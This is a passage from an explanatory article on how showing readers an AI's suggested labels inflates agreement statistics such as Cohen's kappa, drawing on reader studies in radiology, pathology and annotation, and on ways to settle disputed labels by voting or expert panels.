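Overall accuracy can also stay almost the same when the errors people make change a lot. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting unsafe plans by AI agents. Groups of three who saw possible answers suggested by an AI were right on 61.7% of questions, compared with 62.5% for groups without help. But accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions that the AI got wrong when answering alone, and rose by 7.3 percentage points on those it got right. The study did not establish that the assistance caused these differences, but we would expect them if people were adopting the AI's mistakes along with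 its correct answers.

Copying also makes agreement weaker evidence that a label is right. *A Multiphase CT-Based Integrated Deep Learning Framework for Rectal Cancer Detection* reports that when a radiologist and an AI agreed on how far a tumour had spread into the bowel wall, pathology confirmed their answer in 33 of 35 patients. The paper suggests treating agreement as a sign of confidence and reviewing the other cases, which is sensible if the radiologist has not seen the AI's answer. In the example with the 80% accurate AI, an unassisted reader and the AI agree on 710 images and are right about 680 of them, or 96%. If the reader copies the AI's label on half of the images, they agree on 855 and are right about 740, or 87%. A hospital that reviewed only the disagreements would then have fewer images to review, but would leave 115 errors unreviewed instead of 30.

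### Why chance correction cannot remove copying

Kappa's correction for chance does not remove agreement that comes from copying, so a reader who copied every one of the AI's labels would have a kappa of 1. Chance agreement depends only on how often each rater uses each label, and copying may hardly change that. In the running example, chance agreement fell slightly after the reader saw the AI's labels, from 0.804 to 0.795, so kappa discounted slightly less agreement than before.

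A better chance term calculated from the same four counts would not solve the problem either. A reader who never saw the AI's labels could have produced the same table as the assisted reader by agreeing with the AI on 968 images. Any formula that uses only the table would give both readers the same score.

A team that knows the switch rate can work backwards to estimate the unassisted kappa. But measuring the switch rate requires the reader's unassisted labels, which the team could use to calculate the unassisted kappa directly.

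Artstein and Poesio describe the content-analysis researcher Klaus Krippendorff's strict rule that people must label independently if their agreement is to show that others could reproduce the labels. If they consult each other about difficult cases, the data can't be used for that purpose. Much the same problem arises when they all consult the same AI.

AC1 and PABAK don't solve this problem either. Every coefficient in the table below is calculated from the same observed agreement or the same number of disagreements, so they all improve when a reader switches to the AI's label.

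| | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| **Cohen's kappa** | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| **PABAK** | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| **AC1** | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| **Positive agreement** | 0.64 | 0.86 |

When the reader switches to the AI's label in 60% of disagreements, each coefficient moves roughly 60% of the way from its starting value to 1. PABAK and AC1 rise by less than kappa only because they start closer to 1, so they could wrongly appear more resistant to copying.

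AC1 models guesses as coin tosses, so it doesn't account for copying. A reader who doesn't know a label and copies the AI's will always agree with it, and AC1 will treat that agreement much as if the reader had known the label. Gwet's paper also gives methods for calculating standard errors without assuming that raters are independent, but these standard errors measure how precisely a sample of images estimates the coefficient, not how much of the agreement comes from copying.

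### When readers defer mainly on hard images

Readers probably accept an AI's suggestion most often when they are unsure. Copying would therefore raise kappa more than it would if readers copied at random, because most disagreements are about hard images and both readers will tend to copy the AI on the same ones.

Hard images affect kappa even when the reader doesn't copy the AI's label. *Diversity of Decision-Making Models and the Measurement of Interrater Agreement* (Uebersax, 1987) gives the example of a disorder that clinicians recognise in 70% of the people who have it. If every case is equally difficult, two clinicians will both recognise it in 49% of cases (0.7 × 0.7). But if each clinician recognises it 90% of the time in the easier half of cases and 50% of the time in the harder half, both will recognise it in 53%. Each clinician still recognises 70% of cases overall, but they now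 miss more of the same ones.

To see what copying adds, suppose again that half of 1,000 images show a finding, but now 600 of the images are clear, and the readers and the AI always label those correctly. On the other 400, the readers are right 62.5% of the time and the AI 50%, with unrelated errors. Before any copying, the readers are still 85% accurate overall and the AI 80%. Each reader then copies the AI's label on 320 images, either chosen at random from all 1,000 or taken only from the 400 hard ones.

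| | No copying | 320 labels copied at random | 320 labels copied on hard images |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Switch rate** | 0 | 32% | 80% |
| **AI–reader kappa** | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| **Reader–reader kappa** | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| **Readers' accuracy** | 85% | 83.4% | 81.0% |

Copying the AI's label on a clear image changes nothing, because the reader would have given the same label anyway. When readers copy only on hard images, every copied label is one they might otherwise have disputed. Both readers also copy the AI's label on about 256 of the same images, compared with about 102 when they copy at random. Copying on a third of the images therefore removed 80% of the readers' disagreements with the AI, but a team that knew only how often readers copied might conclude that the AI's influence was modest.

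Deferring to the AI on hard images can be a good policy if the AI is better at them than the readers are. If the AI were right about 75% of the hard images instead of 50%, the readers' accuracy would rise to 89% rather than fall to 81%. The reader–reader kappa would be 0.87, almost the same as the 0.86 in the table, so the team would need to know how accurate the AI is on images that readers find hard, which its overall accuracy may not show.

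Researchers can check whether readers defer mostly on hard images by asking them how confident they are before showing them the AI's label, then calculating a switch rate for each level of confidence. A high switch rate on images the reader was confident about would be more worrying, because it might indicate automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion in place of one's own judgement.

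### Shared errors without copying

If readers copy the AI's labels, their errors can become related to the AI's, which is the problem Thompson and Walter warned about. Kappa is then a poor guide to how much labelling errors weaken an association, such as the one between smoking and a finding on the image.

When two readers are 85% accurate on a balanced set and their errors are unrelated, their kappa is 0.49. Its square root, 0.70, equals the share of the true correlation with smoking that their labels would preserve. After both copy half of their labels from the 80% accurate AI, kappa rises to 0.58 and its square root to 0.76, but the share preserved falls to 0.65. With the 90% accurate AI, the share rises to 0.75, but kappa overstates the improvement because its square root rises to 0.81.

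Copying is only one source of related errors. Comparing the unassisted and assisted kappas helps to distinguish it from the others.

| Source of shared errors | Unassisted reader–reader kappa | Unassisted AI–reader kappa | When readers see the AI's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Poor or ambiguous images** | Raised | Raised | No further effect, unless readers copy more on these images |
| **AI trained on a reader's labels** | Not affected | Raised for that reader, and for others with similar habits | No further effect |
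| **Copying** | Not affected | Not affected | AI–reader kappa rises, and reader–reader kappa usually does |

Several studies have found that people and AI systems make correlated errors even when neither copies the other. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the errors of people working without assistance had a correlation of about 0.41 with those of the AI models. The two AI models' errors had a correlation of 0.60 with each other, so a second AI was a less independent check than a group of people. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people and language models also made correlated errors in prediction tasks. Prompts designed to make the models err differently made the correlation negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task.

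Evidence is mixed on whether radiologists and AI have difficulty with the same medical images. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites mammography research in which lesions that were difficult for radiologists were also difficult for AI. But in *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, a pilot study of 30 cases, radiologists did poorly on six and the AI on seven, with only one in common. Chance alone would give an expected overlap of 1.4, so there was no sign of shared weaknesses, though 30 cases are too few to rule them out.

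With a trustworthy reference standard, a team can directly measure how much two raters' errors overlap. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, describe a statistic called error consistency, which applies kappa's formula to whether each rater is right or wrong instead of to the labels. Observed agreement is the share of images on which both raters are right or both are wrong, and expected agreement is the share their accuracies would produce if their errors were unrelated. Correcting for expected agreement is necessary because, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out, two observers who are each right 95% of the time, with unrelated errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of items.

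In the earlier example with the 80% accurate AI, error consistency between the AI and a reader is zero before copying. After the reader copies the AI's label on half of the images, the two are both right or both wrong on 85.5% of images, compared with the 69.5% expected from their accuracies. Error consistency is therefore (0.855 − 0.695) / (1 − 0.695) = 0.52. With the 90% accurate AI, it rises from zero to 0.45, even though copying makes the reader more accurate. Error consistency only shows how far errors overlap, so the team still has to look at accuracy to find out whether the AI helped.

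Without a reference standard, shared errors are hard to detect. *Effects of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic test performance* explains that statistical models that infer the truth from several raters don't automatically solve this, because they usually assume the raters' errors are unrelated. Checking only the disagreements can also leave shared errors in place. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, two radiologists and three AI systems assessed 3,902 scans for bleeding in the skull. The AI systems flagged 24 haemorrhages that the first radiologist had missed, eight of which the second had also missed. The researchers found these because at least one AI system disagreed with the radiologists. They did not adjudicate the 3,517 scans that both radiologists and all three AI systems called negative, so a scan with a haemorrhage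 that all five missed would still count as a correct negative.

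## Experiments with and without visible AI suggestions

Readers usually agree more with each other when they can see an AI's labels. To find out whether the labels are also more accurate, researchers can have people read images with and without the AI, then compare both sets of labels with a reference standard that the AI did not influence.

### Large gains in agreement with no check on accuracy

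Some of the largest gains in agreement come from breast pathology. Solass, Desteffani and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Scoring Improves Interobserver Agreement in Breast Cancer Biomarker Evaluation*, had two pathologists and three medical students score tissue from 50 breast cancers for four proteins that guide treatment: the hormone receptors ER and PR, the growth-factor receptor HER2, and Ki67, which marks dividing cells. All five first scored the slides by eye, then scored them again four weeks later while the software displayed its cell counts and highlighted stained cells.

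| | Pathologists' Fleiss' kappa | Students' Fleiss' kappa | AI differs from the clinical record |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ER** | 0.94 → 1.00 | 0.64 → 0.80 | 3 of 50 cases |
| **PR** | 0.33 → 0.89 | 0.17 → 0.81 | 5 of 50 |
| **Ki67** | 0.58 → 1.00 | 0.18 → 0.92 | 11 of 50 |
| **HER2** | 0.46 → 1.00 | 0.44 → 0.78 | 7 of 49 |

Part of this rise probably comes from better measurement. The Ki67 label depends on whether more than 15% of the tumour's cell nuclei are stained, and two people estimating the percentage by eye will often disagree about whether it exceeds 15%. A program that counts the cells should remove much of this variation.

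But the readers also seem to have converged on the AI's answers. With the AI, Fleiss' kappa for Ki67 across all five readers was 0.95, which implies that they were unanimous on about 47 of the 50 cases. In no case did all five reject the AI's classification, so their unanimous answer must have been the AI's. (The paper also says that all five matched the AI on only 46% of Ki67 cases. That is hard to reconcile with the other figures, unless it refers to exact percentages rather than to the 15% threshold.)

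The study's only outside comparison is with each patient's original pathology report, which nobody re-examined. The AI's label differed from that report in 11 of the 50 Ki67 cases. Since the readers nearly always gave the AI's label, they either corrected about a fifth of the reports or adopted a similar number of AI errors, and kappa would be 1.00 in either case. Solass and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot exclude anchoring, in which people's judgements are drawn towards a value they have already seen. A genetic test called FISH can settle equivocal HER2 scores, but the researchers did not have FISH results for all of those cases.

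Before seeing the AI's output, the pathologists agreed on only 44% of PR cases, yet their kappa was 0.33. If they had been choosing only between positive and negative, as the paper implies, Fleiss' kappa would have been below zero, so the PR labels must have had more than two categories. At least one of the paper's authors works for the company that makes the software.

*AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (2026) reports a similar jump in agreement between readers, from 0.26 to 0.72 on Kendall's tau-b, a measure of how similarly people rank things. The time per image fell from 40 seconds to 23. The AI may have directed readers straight to the right structure, or they may have looked less carefully because they trusted it, and we can't tell which from the agreement or the reading time.

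### Agreement and accuracy rising together

*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of real improvement. Eight pathologists graded 115 slides of tissue from the larynx as normal, low- or high-grade dysplasia (abnormal growth that may become cancer), or invasive cancer. Each read the slides with and without an AI, in random order, at least two weeks apart. Two experts outside the group had set the reference standard by grading the slides separately and then discussing their disagreements.

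Average linearly weighted kappa between pairs of pathologists rose from 0.616 to 0.736. Their agreement with the experts also rose, from roughly the AI's level of 0.675 to 0.73. They still disagreed with the AI on 32% of slides, so they had not simply adopted its labels.

The pathologists also improved at recognising invasive cancer, the diagnosis that matters most. In 312 readings of slides that showed it, the eight pathologists missed about 54 cancers without the AI and about 35 with it, so their sensitivity rose from 82.7% to 88.8%. In five of the readings with the AI, however, a pathologist missed a cancer that they had recognised without it. The AI had wrongly given these slides a less serious grade, which was marked as low-confidence. According to Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues, the less specialised pathologists ignored that warning.

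With the AI's help, kappa rose from 0.73 to 0.81 on slides where the AI was confident, but hardly changed on the others (0.52 to 0.53). The higher overall kappa therefore did not mean that labels for the difficult slides had become more reliable.

The reference standard is imperfect because it rests on expert opinion about the same slides. The AI had also learned from other slides from the same hospital, so its labels and the experts' could reflect some of the same local habits. But the experts were outside the group and did not see the pathologists' labels, so the reference standard still provides much stronger evidence than agreement within the group alone.

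Readers can also benefit from an AI that is less accurate than they are. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, seven radiologists read X-rays of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic condition that makes bones fragile. With AI assistance, their agreement rose from 0.52 to 0.74 per examination and their average accuracy rose from 83.4% to 90.7%, although the AI alone was right on only 74.8% of examinations. Two consultants set the reference standard, with access to clinical details and earlier X-rays that the radiologists did not have.

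Readers' label changes between the two sessions help to explain this. The average radiologist changed the label on 50 of the 336 images.

| | Changes per radiologist | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **To the AI's label** | 37 | 31 | 6 |
| **Away from the AI's label** | 13 | 6 | 7 |

All of the gain in accuracy therefore came from changes towards the AI, even though most of the radiologists disagreed with it in 86 cases and were right in 76 of them. In those 86 cases, at least five of the seven radiologists had independently given the same answer. A radiologist who is nearly alone in seeing a fracture is much more likely to be wrong, and a second opinion is most useful in such cases, even from a mediocre source.

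The radiologists often reported fractures that were not there, perhaps because missing one in such a child is serious, while the AI more often missed real ones. About two-thirds of the radiologists' switches to the AI's label were from "fracture" to "no fracture", and 80% of those changes were correct.

Whether the labels improved depends partly on what one counts. When the researchers scored each fracture separately, the average radiologist found about 165 of the 206 fractures unassisted, but only 159 with the AI. False alarms fell from 59 to 36. Kappa also rose on this count, from 0.53 to 0.66, so one could not tell from kappa that readers were finding fewer fractures. A team labelling images to train a fracture detector might reasonably object to missing about six more fractures.

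Two other studies from 2026 also found gains in both agreement and accuracy. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, Fleiss' kappa among five clinicians rose from 0.49 to 0.61. For the three junior readers, the average area under the ROC curve (AUROC) rose from 0.735 to 0.818. AUROC is the probability that a reader scores a randomly chosen positive image higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

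In *Automated grading and diagnosis of sacroiliitis on CT images*, two radiologists graded inflammation in the joints between the spine and the pelvis, then graded the same scans again with an AI's help. Their kappas with the reference standard rose from 0.745 and 0.720 to 0.872 and 0.862, well above the AI's 0.734. Copying the AI's grades on randomly chosen scans would have left their kappas between their original values and the AI's. They must have been selective about when to follow the AI, or benefited from looking at the scans again. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because the radiologists did not also regrade the scans without the AI.

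The same doubt applies to the fracture study and the breast study, where everyone did the unassisted session first. Practice is unlikely to explain why two experienced pathologists went from 0.58 to 1.00, but it could explain some of the smaller gains. The laryngeal study is more convincing on this point because it randomised the order.

### Readers who hardly changed their scores

Showing readers an AI's output does not always change how much they agree with one another. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (Ponsiglione, Di Costanzo and colleagues, 2026), six readers scored prostate MRI scans from 100 patients on the five-point PI-RADS scale. Each reader scored a scan unassisted, then immediately saw the AI's output and could revise the score. Fleiss' kappa was 0.584 before readers saw the output and 0.573 after.

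Accuracy hardly changed either, with an AUROC for significant cancer of 0.86 without the AI and 0.87 with it. The reference standard was biopsy for most patients and two years of follow-up for others whose scans had looked normal. This is stronger than expert opinion because it does not depend on how anyone read the scans for the study, although biopsy and follow-up can both miss cancers.

The readers revised only 35 of their 600 scores, and residents (doctors still in training) made 19 of those revisions. In 15 cases a reader lowered a suspicious score, but 5 of those patients had significant cancer. In 8 cases a reader raised a low score, and only 1 of those patients had significant cancer. Therefore, 11 of these 23 revisions were in the right direction, about as many as would be expected by chance.

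How the study collected its labels may have contributed to this. In a study of veterinary radiologists, Fogliato and colleagues found that readers who have just recorded an answer can be reluctant to change it. Ponsiglione and colleagues cite an earlier study of the same software that used separate sessions, in which Fleiss' kappa for identifying scores of 4 or 5 rose from 0.22 to 0.36. The studies also differed in other ways, including the version of PI-RADS and the reference standard, so the timing of the AI's output may not fully explain the difference in results. The readers in the 2026 study also worked at a specialist cancer centre and knew each patient's blood-test results, so the AI had less to add.

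In this study, each reader's scores before and after seeing the AI's suggestions had a kappa above 0.95, which the paper presents as agreement within readers. A kappa this high would normally be a sign of consistent reading, but these readers still had their first answer in mind, so it shows only that they seldom revised their scores.

Even so, the AI had some influence that the categorical PI-RADS scores did not capture. Readers also estimated the likelihood of significant cancer on a scale from 0 to 100, and the residents' estimates rose by about 9% after they saw the AI's output.

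### Readers who became more like the AI

An AI can help weaker readers while holding back stronger ones. Gonzalez-Valenzuela, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, studied early tooth decay on dental X-rays. Six students, six general dentists and six dental radiologists assessed 369 tooth surfaces without an AI, and again at least four weeks later with one. Three experienced dental radiologists had agreed on the reference standard. The kappas in the table measure the readers' agreement with that standard, not with each other.

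| | Kappa with the experts | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Students** | 0.59 → 0.66 | 59% → 60% | 95% → 97% |
| **General dentists** | 0.71 → 0.71 | 72% → 64% | 92% → 97% |
| **Dental radiologists** | 0.75 → 0.73 | 78% → 70% | 91% → 94% |
| **AI alone** | 0.67 | 55% | 99% |

The AI rarely raised a false alarm, but it missed nearly half of the decayed surfaces. When using it, all three groups raised fewer false alarms, but the dentists and radiologists missed more decay. With the AI, the average radiologist missed about 12 more of the 152 surfaces where the experts had found decay, and raised about 7 fewer false alarms on the 217 sound surfaces.

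The dentists' kappa stayed at 0.71 because the false alarms they avoided roughly offset the decay they missed. Whether that is a good exchange depends on which is more dangerous, drilling a healthy tooth or overlooking early decay, and kappa does not take this into account.

These results are less certain than the table suggests. Only the students' change in overall accuracy was statistically significant, and the study had limited power to detect changes in the other groups. The experts judged decay from the same X-rays as the readers, so some lesions that readers stopped reporting may not have been real.

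Readers also became more confident with the AI, including when they were wrong. For students and general dentists, the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers narrowed. This is a problem for teams that use readers' confidence to choose which images need another opinion.

Convergence among readers is more encouraging when they all end up performing well. In *From routine full-spine radiographs to decision-oriented Risser stratification* (2026), three spine surgeons judged skeletal maturity on X-rays from 50 patients, with and without an AI. With the AI, the senior surgeon's kappa with an expert consensus rose from 0.71 to 0.75, and the two junior surgeons' kappas rose from 0.55 to 0.75 and from 0.43 to 0.71. However, only the least experienced surgeon's gain in accuracy, from 72% to 86%, was statistically significant.

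### What happens when the suggestion is wrong

These results depend on how often the AI happened to be wrong and on which images. Researchers can study automation bias more directly by choosing the errors themselves. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. The suggestions were correct for all of the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

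| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced (11 radiologists)** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced (11)** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced (5)** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong AI suggestions better than the others, but were still wrong in more than half of those cases. They averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). There were only five of them, so their error rate is imprecise.

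The gap between the two columns may reflect help from correct suggestions as well as harm from wrong ones. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so we don't know how well these radiologists would have done without any. If they would have been right 65% of the time, for example, part of the gap would be due to the correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also cautions that the suggestions were simulated, so the results do not carry over directly to a real product.

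The effect of AI suggestions on overall accuracy depends heavily on how often they are wrong. Based on the table, if 30% of suggestions were wrong, very experienced radiologists would be right on about 71% of mammograms and inexperienced ones on about 62%. If only 10% were wrong and the radiologists responded in the same way, those figures would rise to 79% and 74%. In practice, they might check a more reliable system less carefully, which would offset some of that gain.

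Real AI errors can have a large effect too. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 10 NHS breast screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms unassisted, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers the AI had missed and 14 normal cases it had wrongly marked.

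The readers' median sensitivity for the 14 cancers that the AI had missed fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it, or from 10 cancers to 5 or 6. Pathology had confirmed these cancers, so the additional misses were errors rather than disagreements between experts.

On normal cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% unassisted to 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) shows one of these cases, in which six of the ten readers raised a false alarm unassisted but only two did so with the AI. The AI had given its marks scores of only 35 and 10 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers.

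All of the readers did the unassisted session first, and they may have become less willing to call a mammogram suspicious by the second session. That would also explain the directions in which sensitivity and specificity moved. The eye tracking offers some support for automation bias, because readers fixed their gaze less often on mammograms with cancers that the AI had missed, but the difference was small, at 0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47. The researchers describe the study as a pilot.

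The drop of 32 percentage points also applies only to cancers the AI misses. If it missed one cancer in ten, that drop would reduce overall sensitivity by about 3 points, and a 4-point improvement on the other nine-tenths would more than offset it. RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* (2025) describes an experiment in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With an AI, the radiologists were more accurate and, according to eye tracking, spent more time looking at areas that contained lesions. The AI's marks seem to direct people's attention, which helps when the marks are in the right place.

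False alarms from AI can mislead readers, particularly inexperienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries. Of the scans where the AI had wrongly marked something, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers.

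Experience protected these readers completely, but it did not protect the NHS readers from the AI's misses. One plausible reason is that a miss leaves no mark for the reader to examine and reject.

### Evidence from labelling language and video

People who label language have more experience of correcting machine-generated labels, and medical researchers could copy their methods for studying its effects. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, five trained annotators marked the grammatical structure of 360 sentences. For each sentence, one annotator worked from scratch and a second checked the result, while two others each corrected the output of a different program, either Turbo or RBG. The researchers then scored both programs against all three sets of labels.

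| Labels used as the reference standard | Turbo's accuracy | RBG's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Made from scratch** | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| **Corrected from Turbo's output** | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| **Corrected from RBG's output** | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two programs scored equally well against labels made from scratch, but each scored better than the other against labels that people had made by correcting its own output. A hospital that tests an AI against radiologists' corrections of that AI's drafts should expect the results to be biased in the AI's favour in the same way.

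The corrected labels also seem to have been worse. Where they differed from the labels made from scratch, annotators acting as judges, who did not know which was which, preferred the labels made from scratch 57% to 64% of the time. This comparison slightly favours working from scratch, because two people had worked on those labels and only one on each corrected set. The judges preferred the label made from scratch 74% to 85% of the time when an annotator had approved something that only one program had proposed, but only 52% to 58% of the time when both programs had proposed the same thing.

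The researchers therefore suggest showing people a draft only where several programs agree, and having them do the rest from scratch. This could work for images too, but only if the programs make different mistakes. Two AI systems that miss the same faint tumours would produce matching but incorrect drafts.

Starting from a draft does not always reduce quality. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (2023), Mikulová, Straka and colleagues had four annotators mark the grammar of Czech texts, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by correcting a program's output. When the annotators had no other aids, kappa for the grammatical labels was 0.96 from scratch and 0.99 with the draft, and accuracy was about the same (94.5% and 95.0%). Across all the tasks, working from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long.

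The people responsible for the guidelines set the reference standard by settling every difference between four sets of labels, two made from scratch and two made from a program's draft. If both people working from the draft had accepted one of the program's errors, the two working from scratch would probably have exposed it. Medical teams could use the same arrangement by having at least some readers label each test image without the AI.

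The quality of the draft probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. The Czech program was about 91% accurate on similar text, while the English programs were only 82% accurate on essays by language learners. People correcting a good draft have fewer errors to catch, and the Czech annotators improved on their draft.

AI suggestions may affect agreement on one part of a labelling task more than another. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, 18 annotators marked when events began and ended in ambiguous videos and labelled each event. AI suggestions reduced the average annotation time by 23% and made the annotators more consistent, but the variety of event labels changed only slightly. The researchers think the suggestions mainly gave people a starting point for marking the times, though they do not rule out subtler effects on the labels. In medical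 images, an AI's outline of a tumour could similarly make readers agree on where its edge lies without affecting whether they think it is cancer. A study that asks for both judgements should calculate agreement on each separately.

### When higher agreement reflects better labels

How much kappa rises is a poor guide to whether labels have improved. The pathologists who reached 1.00 on Ki67 may have been correcting old reports or repeating the AI's errors. In the laryngeal study, kappa rose by only 0.12, yet readers missed fewer cancers. A better sign of improvement is that readers still overrule the AI and are usually right when they switch to its label. About five in six switches were correct in the fracture study, but only about half of the revisions in the prostate study were.

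Whether the AI is strong where the readers are weak also matters. The radiologists looking for fractures raised too many false alarms, and a cautious AI helped them withdraw some. The dental radiologists were already much better than their AI at finding decay, so when they became more cautious, the additional lesions they missed outnumbered the false alarms they avoided. A team can check for this before showing anyone the AI's labels by comparing the AI's sensitivity and specificity with those of the team's readers.

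Most of these studies reported accuracy as an average over all images, which can hide how accurate readers are when the AI is wrong. A team with a trustworthy reference standard can report readers' accuracy, with and without the AI's help, separately for images the AI got right and those it got wrong. If the AI's errors are rare, the team will have to add some deliberately, as Taib and colleagues did.

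Asking readers why they changed a label takes little effort and can also help. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents explained why they had revised their mammogram assessments after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the BI-RADS category, they were about as likely to say that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked as that they trusted it more than their own first judgement. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. Readers may not know their own reasons, but those who report an overlooked finding can be asked to point to it.

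## Settling the labels of images on which experts disagree

Qualified readers working separately will label some images differently, however carefully a team plans the readings. The team can settle these disputed images by vote, by discussion among the readers or with outside evidence such as a biopsy. It can also leave them unsettled, by calling them indeterminate or recording how opinion was divided. The choice affects every accuracy score later calculated from the labels and can determine whether an AI seems to have helped the readers who used it.

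### Taking a vote

Voting takes little effort and lets readers keep working separately. In *Ran Score* (2026), six thoracic radiologists independently labelled written reports on chest X-rays, and a label became final if at least four of them agreed. Nobody discussed the reports or had a casting vote. Six readers can split 3–3, which is one reason to use an odd number.

A vote improves accuracy most when readers make unrelated errors. Suppose half of the images show a finding and each reader is right 85% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, the majority of three readers will be right on about 94% of images. Kappa would be 0.77 between the majority votes of two such panels of three, compared with 0.49 between two single readers.

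Now suppose that readers are always right on the easiest 60% of images and right 62.5% of the time on the rest. Each reader is still 85% accurate overall, but the majority of three is right on only 87% of images. Voting therefore helps little on images that everybody finds hard, which are usually the disputed ones.

A team can also call an image positive if any reader does, which helps with findings that are easy to overlook. Three readers who each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and whose errors are unrelated, would together have a sensitivity of 99% but a specificity of 86%. If 5% of images showed the finding, nearly three-quarters of the resulting positives would be false.

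### Two panels reading the same chest X-rays

Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, tested how well a second panel would reproduce the labels from different procedures. Nine radiologists formed two panels, and three from each panel read each of 1,100 chest X-rays from hospitals in India. The six readers of each X-ray first labelled it independently.

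The three readers in each panel then discussed their disagreements through a website. In each round they labelled the X-ray again and left comments for the other two. The comments were anonymous to stop one forceful colleague from dominating. Two rounds resolved 88% of disagreements, and a majority vote settled the rest. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha between single readers from different panels, and then between the two panels.

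| | Single readers | Majority vote | Positive if any reader says so | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fracture** | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| **Enlarged heart** | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| **Airspace opacity** | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| **Pneumothorax** | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| **Oedema (fluid in the lungs)** | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| **Nodule** | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

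Majority voting raised agreement on all six findings. Discussion raised it further for fractures and oedema but made little difference to most of the others. Agreement on nodules fell slightly, because one panel often chose "hedge" for possible nodules, and the researchers counted that as positive.

The results differ because readers disagree for different reasons. With fractures, one reader usually saw a thin break that the others had missed but accepted once they knew where to look. With an enlarged heart, readers disagreed about where normal size ends. In one case, an outvoted reader measured the heart against the width of the chest and persuaded the other two. With airspace opacities, all the readers could see a white patch but disagreed about what to call it.

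Duggan and colleagues recommend counting a fracture if any reader reports one, and using clear written thresholds and discussion for oedema and enlarged hearts. They think a majority vote may be enough to settle disputes about what to call a finding, though some cases need another kind of scan. The advice is sensible, but a high alpha is not enough to support the any-reader rule. The researchers had no CT scans to check the fractures, so they could not tell how many of the extra ones were real.

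### Whether agreement reached by discussion is independent

Panel members who have discussed an image are no longer independent in the sense Cohen required. They agree partly because they were asked to try to agree, so a kappa calculated between them afterwards would be almost useless as a measure of reliability.

Duggan and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing panels whose members conferred among themselves but had no contact with the other panel. The alpha of 0.74 for fractures is therefore a fair estimate of how well another panel would reproduce the labels. It does not show that the labels are right, because both panels saw the same X-rays without clinical information and would both miss a fracture that is not visible on an X-ray.

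The comparison also showed disagreements that a study with only one panel would have missed. Both panels discussed a possible pneumothorax on one X-ray, and one reached a consensus that it was there while the other agreed that it was not.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, argue that when two doctors disagree and a third decides, the third doctor's label is only another opinion. A different adjudicator might have chosen the other label. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in medical text, notes that teams often treat adjudication as final and do it only once. Its researchers gave some of their material to two adjudicators to see whether the two agreed.

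*Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of patients with ear problems, used a design that imaging teams could copy. Two panels of three experts divided the patients between them, except for 20 whom both panels assessed so that the researchers could measure agreement between panels. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, a systematic review, suggests a check that needs only one panel, which reassesses a sample of patients without seeing its first decisions. A second panel is a stronger test, because a single panel will bring the same habits to both assessments.

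If the team will use the labels to judge an AI, the panel should not see the AI's answers. The ear experts did not see the results of most of the tests under study, since the tests would otherwise have been judged partly against their own results.

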